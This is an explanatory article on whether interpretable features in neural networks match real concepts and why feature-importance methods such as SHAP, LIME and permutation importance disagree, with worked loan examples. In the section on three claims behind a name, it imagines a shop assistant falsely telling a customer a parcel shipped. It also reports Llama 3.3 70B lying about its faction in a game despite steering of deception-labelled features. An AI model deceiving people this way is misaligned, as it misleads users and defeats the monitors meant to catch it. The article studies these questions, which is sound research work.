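# Do Interpretable Model Features Correspond to Real-World Concepts, and Are Feature Importance Rankings Valid?

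## What is a feature, and what could it correspond to?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in numbers, such as the entries on a loan application, and outputs a number, such as the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. To fit the model, the computer adjusts the function's constants until the outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or, in a large model, can simply read it off the constants. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the rule is.

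The word "feature" has two meanings in this field. An *input feature* is one variable given to the model, such as income or the brightness of a pixel. An *internal feature* is a part of the model's internal workings that researchers treat as a unit of what the model represents. Studies of input features usually produce an importance ranking, which orders the inputs by how much they contribute to the model's outputs on average. Studies of internal features usually produce names for them, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". A convincing ranking or name can still be wrong, and in more than one way.

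### Internal features

A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots and image classifiers, computes its output in a series of steps called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A list of 4,000 activations defines a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron. To measure how active a direction is on an input, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products.

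Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes internal features harder to name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores a possible reason. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others, so a single neuron helps represent many features. The directions interfere slightly, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

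Researchers disagree about what counts as an internal feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions, leaned towards one and warned against settling the matter early. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task) among the things the word can refer to, and treats the ambiguity as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word more strictly, for a geometric structure in activation space that is tied to a concept and that, when turned up or down, should change the behaviour associated with that concept. In the looser usage, an internal feature is any neuron or direction that someone has treated as a unit, and the network may or may not use it.

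The word "feature" is also used both for something inside the network and for what it represents. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean a direction in activation space or the bridge itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends the terms philosophers use, in which the direction is the *vehicle* and the bridge is the *content*. Researchers who have found a vehicle still need to establish its content.

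The content is usually meant to be a concept, a category or property that people can state and apply to new cases. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) describes what concepts do and leaves aside what they ultimately are. Concepts let people sort things. Someone who has the concept of a metro can recognize the Munich and London systems as metros and tell fairly well whether another railway is one. Concepts also make tasks possible, as when a child who has learned addition solves sums she has never seen. People can have a concept to different degrees, so the same child may fail when a sum includes a negative number. A network could likewise contain something that sorts common cases as the concept of a metro does but gets rare ones wrong.

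### The model and the world

A bank might fit a model to its past loans to predict which applicants will default. Two of the inputs are income and the debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. Someone who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 towards debts has a ratio of 25 per cent. If their income rises to $5,000 and their debt payments stay the same, the ratio falls to 20 per cent. Across many applicants, the ratio tends to fall as income rises. Two inputs are correlated when they tend to move together or, as here, in opposite directions. Statisticians measure linear correlation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 means that the data points lie on a straight line.

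Suppose the correlation in the bank's records is −0.8. Two models could then predict defaults about equally well, one relying almost entirely on income and the other on the ratio. Income would top one ranking and come near the bottom of the other. Both rankings could be *faithful*, meaning that each accurately reflects what its model computes. The bank couldn't learn from either ranking whether people default because of low income, heavy debts, or something else that goes with both, such as unstable work.

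That is a question about the *data-generating process*, the real mechanism that produces the inputs and the outcome. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) writes it as y ~ F(X) + ε(X), where the outcome y depends on the inputs X through a true function F, plus an error that no model can remove. The bank's fitted model is an estimate of F, which is generally unknown except in simulated data. It is easy to forget the difference between the model and F when reading a ranking. Most attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, measure association. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), their scores can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about the data-generating process that people rarely state.

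*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right target for feature attributions depends on who is using them. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know what would change this model's decision, so the attributions should be true to the model. A biologist looking for the genes that govern response to a cancer drug uses the model only to learn about the cells, so she needs attributions that are true to the data.

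Chen and colleagues tested the idea with two versions of SHAP, an attribution method that averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. One version credits only the inputs that the model uses, and the other lets correlated inputs share credit. On real loan records, they moved each applicant's inputs to their average values in the order each version ranked them. The first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. On gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes picked at random out of 1,000, so they knew the true causes. The credit-sharing version recovered more of those genes.

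### Three claims behind a name

The inputs on the bank's application form already have names, but researchers have to name internal features themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of internal features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model (a network that produces text) made by Anthropic. They used sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Some of the features responded to lying and deception. Templeton and colleagues cautioned against inferring too much from this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

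Imagine an assistant, built on a model of this kind, that answers the customers of an online shop. Researchers find an internal feature in it, see that the texts on which it is most active all concern lies and frauds, and label it "deception". The shop would like to use it as an alarm. Three separate claims are in play:

- *Fit*: when the feature is active, the concept in its name is present in the text.
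- *Use*: the model's output depends on the feature.
- *Tracking*: the feature's activity rises and falls with some real condition beyond the wording of the text.

Templeton and colleagues tried to show that their own example features had properties close to fit and use, under the headings "specificity" and "influence on behavior". Fit doesn't require a feature to be active whenever its concept is present, so a feature that is active only on texts about deceit can fit that concept even if it is inactive on most such texts.

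Some of these claims can be true of a feature while others are false. Suppose the shop's logs contain messages in which the assistant told a customer that a parcel had gone out, although the order record in its context showed otherwise. Suppose also that the feature is active on those messages, on other cases where somebody misleads somebody, and on hardly anything else. Its name would then fit, and it would track what is happening. But if no later layer used the feature, it would play no part in the model's output, and deleting it would leave every reply unchanged.

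In another version, the feature is active whenever one party knows something that another does not. It responds to the false parcel messages, but also to surprise parties, sealed bids and exam questions. The feature tracks a real condition and affects what the assistant chooses to explain, but "deception" is the wrong name for it.

The feature may instead respond to the vocabulary of deceit. It is active on spy novels, fraud reports and warnings about scams, and removing it makes the assistant worse at discussing them. So the name fits and the model uses the feature. But its activity stays near zero on the false parcel messages, which are short and polite. An alarm based on it would go off when a customer asked about a thriller and miss the assistant's own falsehoods. In each version, two of the claims hold and the third fails, so establishing two does not establish the third.

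It can be hard to tell which claim has failed. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that the language model Llama 3.3 70B lied about its faction in a game. The experimenters turned down, and then up, features that an automatic procedure had labelled as related to deception, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model kept lying either way, although the same kind of adjustment to a feature for bananas did stop it from talking about bananas. The deception labels may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the lying depended on other parts of the network.

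Deception is also a difficult concept to apply. Williams and colleagues describe the standard philosophical account, on which deceiving means causing a false belief on purpose and lying means asserting something one does not believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve false statements without lies, while a feint in sport deceives without any statement. It is controversial whether language models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. The assistant's message about the parcel might be a lie or only an error, and we cannot tell which from the order record.

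Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw finer distinctions, based on philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. An internal state may carry information about the world, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can read, and later stages may use it. The output of the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might hold an easily readable record of the texture of a maze's walls, even though this information doesn't help the rat find food.

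Carrying information is a weak condition for representation, since a heart rate carries information about excitement without representing it. The condition also doesn't account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field reaches for things on the wrong side, even though the flipped image carries as much information as the normal one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises Harding's criteria for representation in language models, which address both weaknesses: the activations must carry the information, the system must use it, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent their subject. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The condition seems hard to drop when a feature is used as an alarm for deception, because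 the alarm can only be false if the feature represents deception.

Fit, use and tracking also apply to the loan model. Fit is not guaranteed even for a column headed "income", which may hold whatever figure applicants chose to type. Whether the model uses that column, and whether income has any bearing on repayment, are separate questions.

### The missing answer key

The bank can check input features against the facts by comparing stated incomes with payslips. It can also change the income on an application and run the model again. But no document lists a language model's internal features, so nobody can check a proposed list directly.

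Elhage and colleagues got round this by choosing the features themselves, so that they could see how a network stored each one. They generated lists of numbers in which each entry represented one feature and was zero with a set probability, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. They then trained small networks to compress, for example, 20 entries into 5 dimensions and reconstruct them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, notes that synthetic experiments can compare a result with the known answer, while studies of language models have to test their interpretations by other means. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging a set of features and used the sparse autoencoder's training loss as a proxy. A decomposition can also look plausible without being the one the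 model uses, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which of these is the true level, and a network may likewise allow several good decompositions for different purposes. If so, the search for one right list of features is misguided. A direction's label could still be wrong, though, because there are facts about what the direction responds to and what depends on it.

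### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists cannot directly observe traits such as honesty or intelligence, so they have no known true values to check a new test against. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two requirements for such tests. *Convergent validity* means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. *Discriminant validity* means that the measure does not respond to similar but different things.

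Agreement between methods is evidence of validity only if the methods are different. Campbell and Fiske used the word "reliability" for agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, such as giving the same test twice. In one of their examples, a study of schoolchildren published in 1934, pupils' ratings of one another's courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the scores depended far more on the method than on the trait.

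Campbell and Fiske's classic example of a failure of discrimination was a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Scores on its sense of humour section correlated .31 with scores on its section about recognising mental states. They correlated .40 with scores on the vocabulary section of a test of general mental alertness, even though the two sections differed in both subject and method. The other correlations were similar, so Campbell and Fiske saw no support for social intelligence as a separate dimension.

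Both demands also apply to the shop's assistant. There is convergence if the "deception" feature picks out the same conversations as a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations) and as human readers who have the order records. This evidence is stronger if the probe's training examples were not also used to name the feature. Testing discrimination requires conversations that only resemble deception, such as fiction, jokes and honest errors. In the bank's case, two importance methods may agree only because they treat correlated inputs the same way, which is closer to reliability than to validity. Neither demand tests whether the model uses a feature, so the deception feature that no later layer uses would pass both.

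## How are importance scores computed, and why do they disagree?

Analysts measure how much an input matters by comparing what the model does with and without it. But a fitted model needs a value for every input, so they can't just leave one out. They can instead shuffle the input's values, refit the model without it, change it slightly, or replace it with values from other cases. These methods give different scores, even for a model simple enough to understand by inspection.

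Suppose a bank knows each applicant's income (X1) and monthly spending (X2). It has rescaled both to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.9. A loan officer gives each applicant a score, Y, that equals X1 exactly. The model has learned this rule perfectly, so f(x1, x2) = x1, and spending doesn't affect its output. One applicant has x1 = x2 = 1, one standard deviation above average on both inputs, so the model's output for her is 1.

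### Scores based on prediction error

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(Zⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here E is the average over cases, L is the loss (a measure of how bad a prediction is), Zⱼ is the shuffled input, and X₋ⱼ is all the other inputs. The model stays the same.

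With squared error as the loss, the bank's model starts with an error of 0. Shuffling income gives each applicant somebody else's, and the error becomes E[(X1 − Z1)²] = E[X1²] − 2E[X1Z1] + E[Z1²] = 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The middle term is 0 because the shuffled incomes are independent of the real ones. So income scores 2. Shuffling spending changes no prediction, so spending scores 0. A model that predicted the average for everybody would have an error of only 1. The shuffled model does worse because its predictions still vary with income, but with the wrong person's income.

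*Leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO, removes the input altogether ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). The analyst fits a new model f₋ⱼ to the remaining inputs and compares the errors:

LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Without income, the bank must predict Y from spending. The best prediction under squared error is the average income of people with that level of spending, which is 0.9 × X2. Its error is E[(X1 − 0.9X2)²] = 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, so income scores 0.19. Refitting without spending does not increase the error, so spending again scores 0.

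Income's score has fallen from 2 to 0.19 because the refitted model can use spending as a substitute, which the original model can't do. A variant called conditional feature importance gives a score in between. It keeps the original model but replaces each applicant's income with that of a random applicant who spends the same amount. The real and replacement incomes vary independently around 0.9 × X2, each with variance 0.19, so the error is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38.

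All of these scores assign spending no importance, although spending alone could predict 81 per cent of the variance in Y. Ewald and colleagues distinguish between unconditional and conditional associations. An input has an unconditional association with the outcome if it helps to predict the outcome by itself, and a conditional association if it still helps once the other inputs are available. Spending has only an unconditional association with Y.

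Error-based rankings also differ on real data. Ewald and colleagues fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 inputs. The model explained about 90 per cent of the variance. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six inputs, but in different orders, so an analyst could not clearly tell from them which input influenced rentals most.

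### Scores for a single prediction

An applicant who wants to understand her own result needs importance scores for her case alone. The simplest score is the *gradient*, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the slope of the output with respect to input i at her values. In the example, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for spending.

A slope describes only very small changes. Suppose the bank capped the model's output at 2. For someone with an income of 3, a slight change in income would make no difference, so the gradient would be 0, even though income is the whole reason for her high score. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by adding up slopes along a straight line from a reference case, the baseline b, to the actual case x. The formula, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give it, is

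IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves from the baseline to the case. With the cap in place and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first two-thirds of the way to an income of 3 and 0 after that. Income therefore scores 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is the full difference in output between the baseline and the case.

In the uncapped example, the slope for income is always 1, so with a baseline of (0, 0), an average applicant, income scores 1 and spending 0. With a baseline of (2, 2), a much richer applicant, income scores (1 − 2) × 1 = −1, because the same income is now below the baseline and lowers the output relative to it. The baseline can also change which input ranks first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x1 × x2, at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) splits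 the credit equally, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x2, because only x2 differs from the baseline.

*LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one case with a simpler one. It generates many altered versions z of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight π(z) to the versions closest to the original. It then picks the simple model g, usually a linear one, that minimises

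Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores. The bank's model is already linear, so without a penalty LIME recovers it exactly, with coefficients of 1 and 0.

A LIME coefficient is a slope, so it doesn't measure how much the input contributed to this output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) converts the slope to a contribution by multiplying it by the input's value minus its average. For the applicant's income, that is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The contribution equals the slope here, but for an applicant with an average income, the slope would still be 1 and the contribution would be 0.

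### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the output one expects when only the inputs in the set S are present. With d inputs in all, the score of input i is

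φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the inputs. The second is the change in expected output from adding i to S. An input's SHAP score is therefore the average change from adding it, taken over all orderings. Two inputs have only two orderings, so each score is the average of two changes.

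The formula doesn't settle what v(S) is when some inputs are absent. *Marginal SHAP* fills the gaps with values drawn from the whole population, regardless of the inputs that are present. *Conditional SHAP* draws them from cases that match the present inputs. In symbols, with x_S for the present values and X_R for the rest, marginal SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] and conditional SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. For the applicant with x1 = x2 = 1, they differ in one place:

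| Inputs present | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Spending only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When SHAP keeps only her spending, the marginal version replaces her income with a random person's, which is 0 on average. The conditional version replaces it with the income of someone who spends as much as she does, which is 0.9 on average.

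Under the marginal version, income raises the expected output from 0 to 1 whether it comes first or second, so it scores 1. Spending never changes the expected output, so it scores 0. Under the conditional version, income adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes after spending, so it scores (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. Spending adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45, even though the model never uses it.

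*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two mathematical properties that account for much of SHAP's appeal. A method is *complete* if the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output, f(x) − E[f(X)]. Marginal and conditional SHAP are both complete, and in the bank example their scores, 1 + 0 and 0.55 + 0.45, both add up to 1. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, f(x) = f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + …, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP is linear, but conditional SHAP is not when inputs are correlated. The bank's model is x1 plus a function of spending that is always 0, so linearity requires a score of 0 for spending, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.45. Conditional SHAP is linear only in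 the weaker sense that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that SHAP is the only additive method with three desirable properties, including a version of completeness. But the theorem holds for any choice of v, so it doesn't establish whether 1 and 0 or 0.55 and 0.45 are the right scores.

Researchers disagree about which v to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate, and suggested treating the inputs as independent as an approximation. That turns the conditional version into the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal version is the correct one. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number someone types into the program. Changing that number doesn't change the other entries, even if real income and spending are closely related. Marginal SHAP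 therefore measures an entry's effect on the output. In their example, the model is again f = x1, and the two inputs, each 0 or 1, always have the same value. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each a score of 1/4, so the unused input gets as much credit as the used one.

The case against marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a high income with very low spending. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for this reason in risk management. Chen and colleagues' loan and leukaemia experiments suggest that each version works better for its own purpose. Janzing and colleagues' argument seems decisive about what the program does with its inputs, but the applicant's spending does reveal something about the score she will get.

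Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional SHAP", which can mislead because the intervention sets the program's inputs and ignores how those inputs affect each other in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for these effects. If income drives spending, then making the applicant spend more would not raise her income, so v(spending only) is 0 and the scores are 1 and 0. If spending drove income, v(spending only) would be 0.9 and the scores 0.55 and 0.45. The data and the model are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the direction of cause and effect from another source.

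Computing SHAP scores exactly requires v for every subset of the inputs, which is four subsets for two inputs but over a million for twenty. Most software therefore estimates the scores. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights that, unlike LIME's usual ones, make the coefficients SHAP scores. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, KernelSHAP is marginal by default, and TreeSHAP, a fast exact method for models built from decision trees, offers both a marginal version and one based on the paths that training cases took through the trees. Scores reported as "SHAP values" may therefore differ because they were computed with different versions.

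### From single cases to a ranking

Permutation importance and LOCO already average over many cases, so sorting their scores gives a ranking. SHAP, LIME and gradient scores are computed for single cases and can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when averaged. In the bank's example, the average marginal SHAP score for income is 0 because half the applicants earn more than average and half earn less. Analysts therefore usually rank inputs by their average absolute score.

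For an applicant with values x1 for income and x2 for spending, marginal SHAP gives income a score of x1 and spending a score of 0. Conditional SHAP gives income x1 − 0.45x2 and spending 0.45x2. The average absolute scores for income and spending are about 0.80 and 0 with marginal SHAP, and about 0.50 and 0.36 with conditional SHAP, so both methods rank income first. These averages don't show that conditional SHAP reverses the order for some applicants. For example, an applicant with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1 has conditional scores of 0.05 for income and 0.45 for spending.

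The table shows the results for the two inputs and the question each number is used to answer. The last five rows are for the applicant with x1 = x2 = 1.

| Score | Income | Spending | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | How much worse does this model predict if everyone gets somebody else's value? |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | How much worse would a new model predict without this input? |
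| Gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output change as this input changes slightly? |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | How much of the change in output since the baseline comes from this input? |
| LIME coefficient | 1 | 0 | What is this input's slope in the best simple model near this case? |
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 0 | How much does entering this value into the program change its output, on average? |
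| Conditional SHAP | 0.55 | 0.45 | How much does learning this value change the output we should expect, on average? |

All of these numbers are exact, so nothing has gone wrong in any of the calculations.

### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and financial firms, 22 of whom almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the sizes of scores from different methods. They cared whether the methods ranked the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same signs.

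Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k inputs that two methods have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared inputs in the same position, *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign, and *signed rank agreement* counts only those that match on both. Suppose one method's top three inputs are income, age and debt, in that order, and another's are income, debt and savings. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 1/3 because only income is in the same position. The other two measures, *rank correlation* and *pairwise rank agreement*, compare how the methods order any set of inputs the user chooses.

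They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the case), the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. One data set held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS would rate each one as high or low risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on German credit records, which have 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where every word is an input. In the articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

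On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with gradient-times-input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is roughly what one would expect, since the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. The two can give different rankings even in a simple model like f = 3a + b. For an applicant with a = 0 and b = 2, the slopes are 3 and 1, so a ranks first, but the contributions relative to a baseline of 0 are 0 and 2, so b ranks first.

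On images, agreement varied between pairs of methods. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches of each picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Later studies suggest that the amount of disagreement depends on the data and on which methods are compared. In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) used SHAP and permutation importance on two collections of network traffic and found that the most important inputs usually differed between methods. By contrast, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that on a heart-disease data set, KernelSHAP and a method designed for decision trees gave the same top ten inputs in the same order, while LIME ranked them differently.

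Rankings can also disagree when the method stays the same but the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that made the same predictions, across 20 data sets. In 76.8 per cent of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the top three inputs. Each ranking may be right about its own model, as with the two loan models, where one relied on income and the other on the debt-to-income ratio.

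### Error or different questions?

Many practitioners take disagreement as a sign that at least one method is wrong. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denying it. The data scientist would trust the model under the first explanation but not under the second. Krishna and colleagues suggest that because complex models are hard to approximate, different methods may produce "differently false explanations" of them.

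Others think that methods disagree mostly because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that they share the same v, baseline, path and way of altering inputs. The bankruptcy case could be an example, since one past bankruptcy may raise an applicant's risk compared with having none and lower it compared with having three. Income in the worked example similarly scored 1 against one baseline and −1 against another.

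*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces all disagreement among methods that score the same kind of thing to two choices: how to fill in absent inputs, and how to divide up interactions, which are effects that depend on several inputs at once. The marginal and conditional scores for the bank's applicant differ because of the first choice. The second choice matters for a model term such as 3ab, where a is standard normal and b is independently either 1 or −1 with equal probability. At a = b = 1, the term equals 3. Adding a when b is absent changes the expected output by 0, because the two values of b cancel out. Adding a when b is present changes it by 3. SHAP takes the average, 1.5. All three numbers correctly describe the same term. When the data include only cases where b = 1, the term is just 3a and the three methods agree. *GRANITE* uses this fact to divide the data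 automatically into regions where the methods give similar scores.

Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found can be explained by differences in what the methods measure. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for the COMPAS data they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven inputs, so random sampling can't be the main cause. The strongest and most consistent disagreements on those data were between methods that measure different quantities. But the researchers didn't test how much disagreement would remain if the methods shared a baseline and a way of filling in absent inputs, so some of the disagreement could still be error.

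Some disagreement is certainly error, because LIME can rank inputs differently when it is run again on the same case. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), two runs of LIME on the same cases with different random seeds had a median rank correlation of 0.944. That is high, but running LIME again still changed the ranking more than replacing exact ages with a few age bands did. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP can also produce unstable rankings, even when the scores hardly change, because a tiny change is enough to swap two inputs with similar scores.

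A method can also produce results that don't reflect what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that highlights parts of an image, is the clearest example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which the highlighted areas looked much the same after they replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

If importance scores disagree because they answer different questions, it is more useful to state the question first and then check the scores against it. Otherwise, a defender can always find some question that a given score answers. Selbæk and Hammer ask how well an explanation lets one rebuild the model's predictions. They turn each input's scores into a curve, add up the curves, and compare the total with the model's output on new cases. Across 13 real data sets and 9 artificial ones, the best method depended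 on whether the inputs were related. With independent inputs, partial dependence plots (curves of the average output at each value of an input) did slightly better than SHAP, while SHAP did best on real data with dependent inputs.

In the bank's example, marginal SHAP passes this test perfectly. Conditional SHAP gives the curves 0.595x1 and 0.45x2, whose sum reproduces about 96 per cent of the variance in the model's output. It gives almost half the credit for a prediction to spending, which the model doesn't use, but still scores well because spending is a good stand-in for income. The test measures how much an explanation lets us predict, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation identifies the inputs the model uses.

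In practice, few people choose an explanation method by first stating the question they want it to answer. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements where it was an option, and gradient-times-input in 7 per cent. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched their intuitions, or that it was the usual choice for tables of data. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, only two mentioned measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuitions is especially risky because it hides cases where a model does something unexpected.

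*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another response, which is to train models so that different explanation methods give similar scores, with the developer setting how much they agree. This might produce models that are easier to describe, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness. *Feature salience* (2026) tested many attribution methods on image classifiers, adding watermarks to some of the pictures. With most methods, a watermark raised the importance of its part of the picture, but lowered it when the experimenters inverted the colour coding. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue to the right answer during training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in its importance. The methods agreed largely because they all responded to pixel brightness.

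## Why do correlated inputs change the ranking?

Income and spending had a correlation of 0.9 in the bank's example, and real data sets contain many such pairs, like loan size and monthly repayment. Correlation changes importance rankings because it makes some methods test the model on cases that could never occur, and because it divides the credit for one strong influence among several inputs.

### Testing a model on impossible cases

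If a model's inputs include age and employment status, shuffling age to measure permutation importance can produce a child who is retired. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, and *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) mentions people who graduated from high school before they were born. The model had no similar cases to learn from, so it has to extrapolate when it makes predictions for such people. Marginal SHAP has the same problem when it fills in absent inputs.

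Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed how extrapolation can give a useless input a high score. They generated 200 cases with two inputs, x1 and x2, correlated at 0.9. The outcome was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 had no effect on it. They then trained a random forest. Each tree divides the possible inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each rectangle.

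The training cases all lay near the diagonal where x1 and x2 are similar, and there the forest learned roughly the right rule. Shuffling x2 creates cases with a high x1 and a low x2, in a corner with almost no data. In each tree, the rectangle that covers this corner must also contain some training cases. In some trees these cases have two high inputs, and in others two low inputs. The forest's prediction in the corner therefore depends on x2, so shuffling x2 increases the error.

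Neural networks also extrapolate badly, but their problem is that predictions far from the data vary a lot between training runs. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained networks on 100 samples with two almost identical inputs that mattered about equally. The inputs had similar average permutation scores, 0.47 and 0.51. But the scores varied across samples, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.19, and in many samples one input scored much higher than the other.

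A linear model can avoid the problem if the true relationship is linear, because it then extrapolates correctly beyond the data. Hooker and Mentch also simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first two had weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked these two above three independent inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly. For a linear model with standardised inputs, the permutation score is 2β², where β is the input's weight, so the correlation does not affect it.

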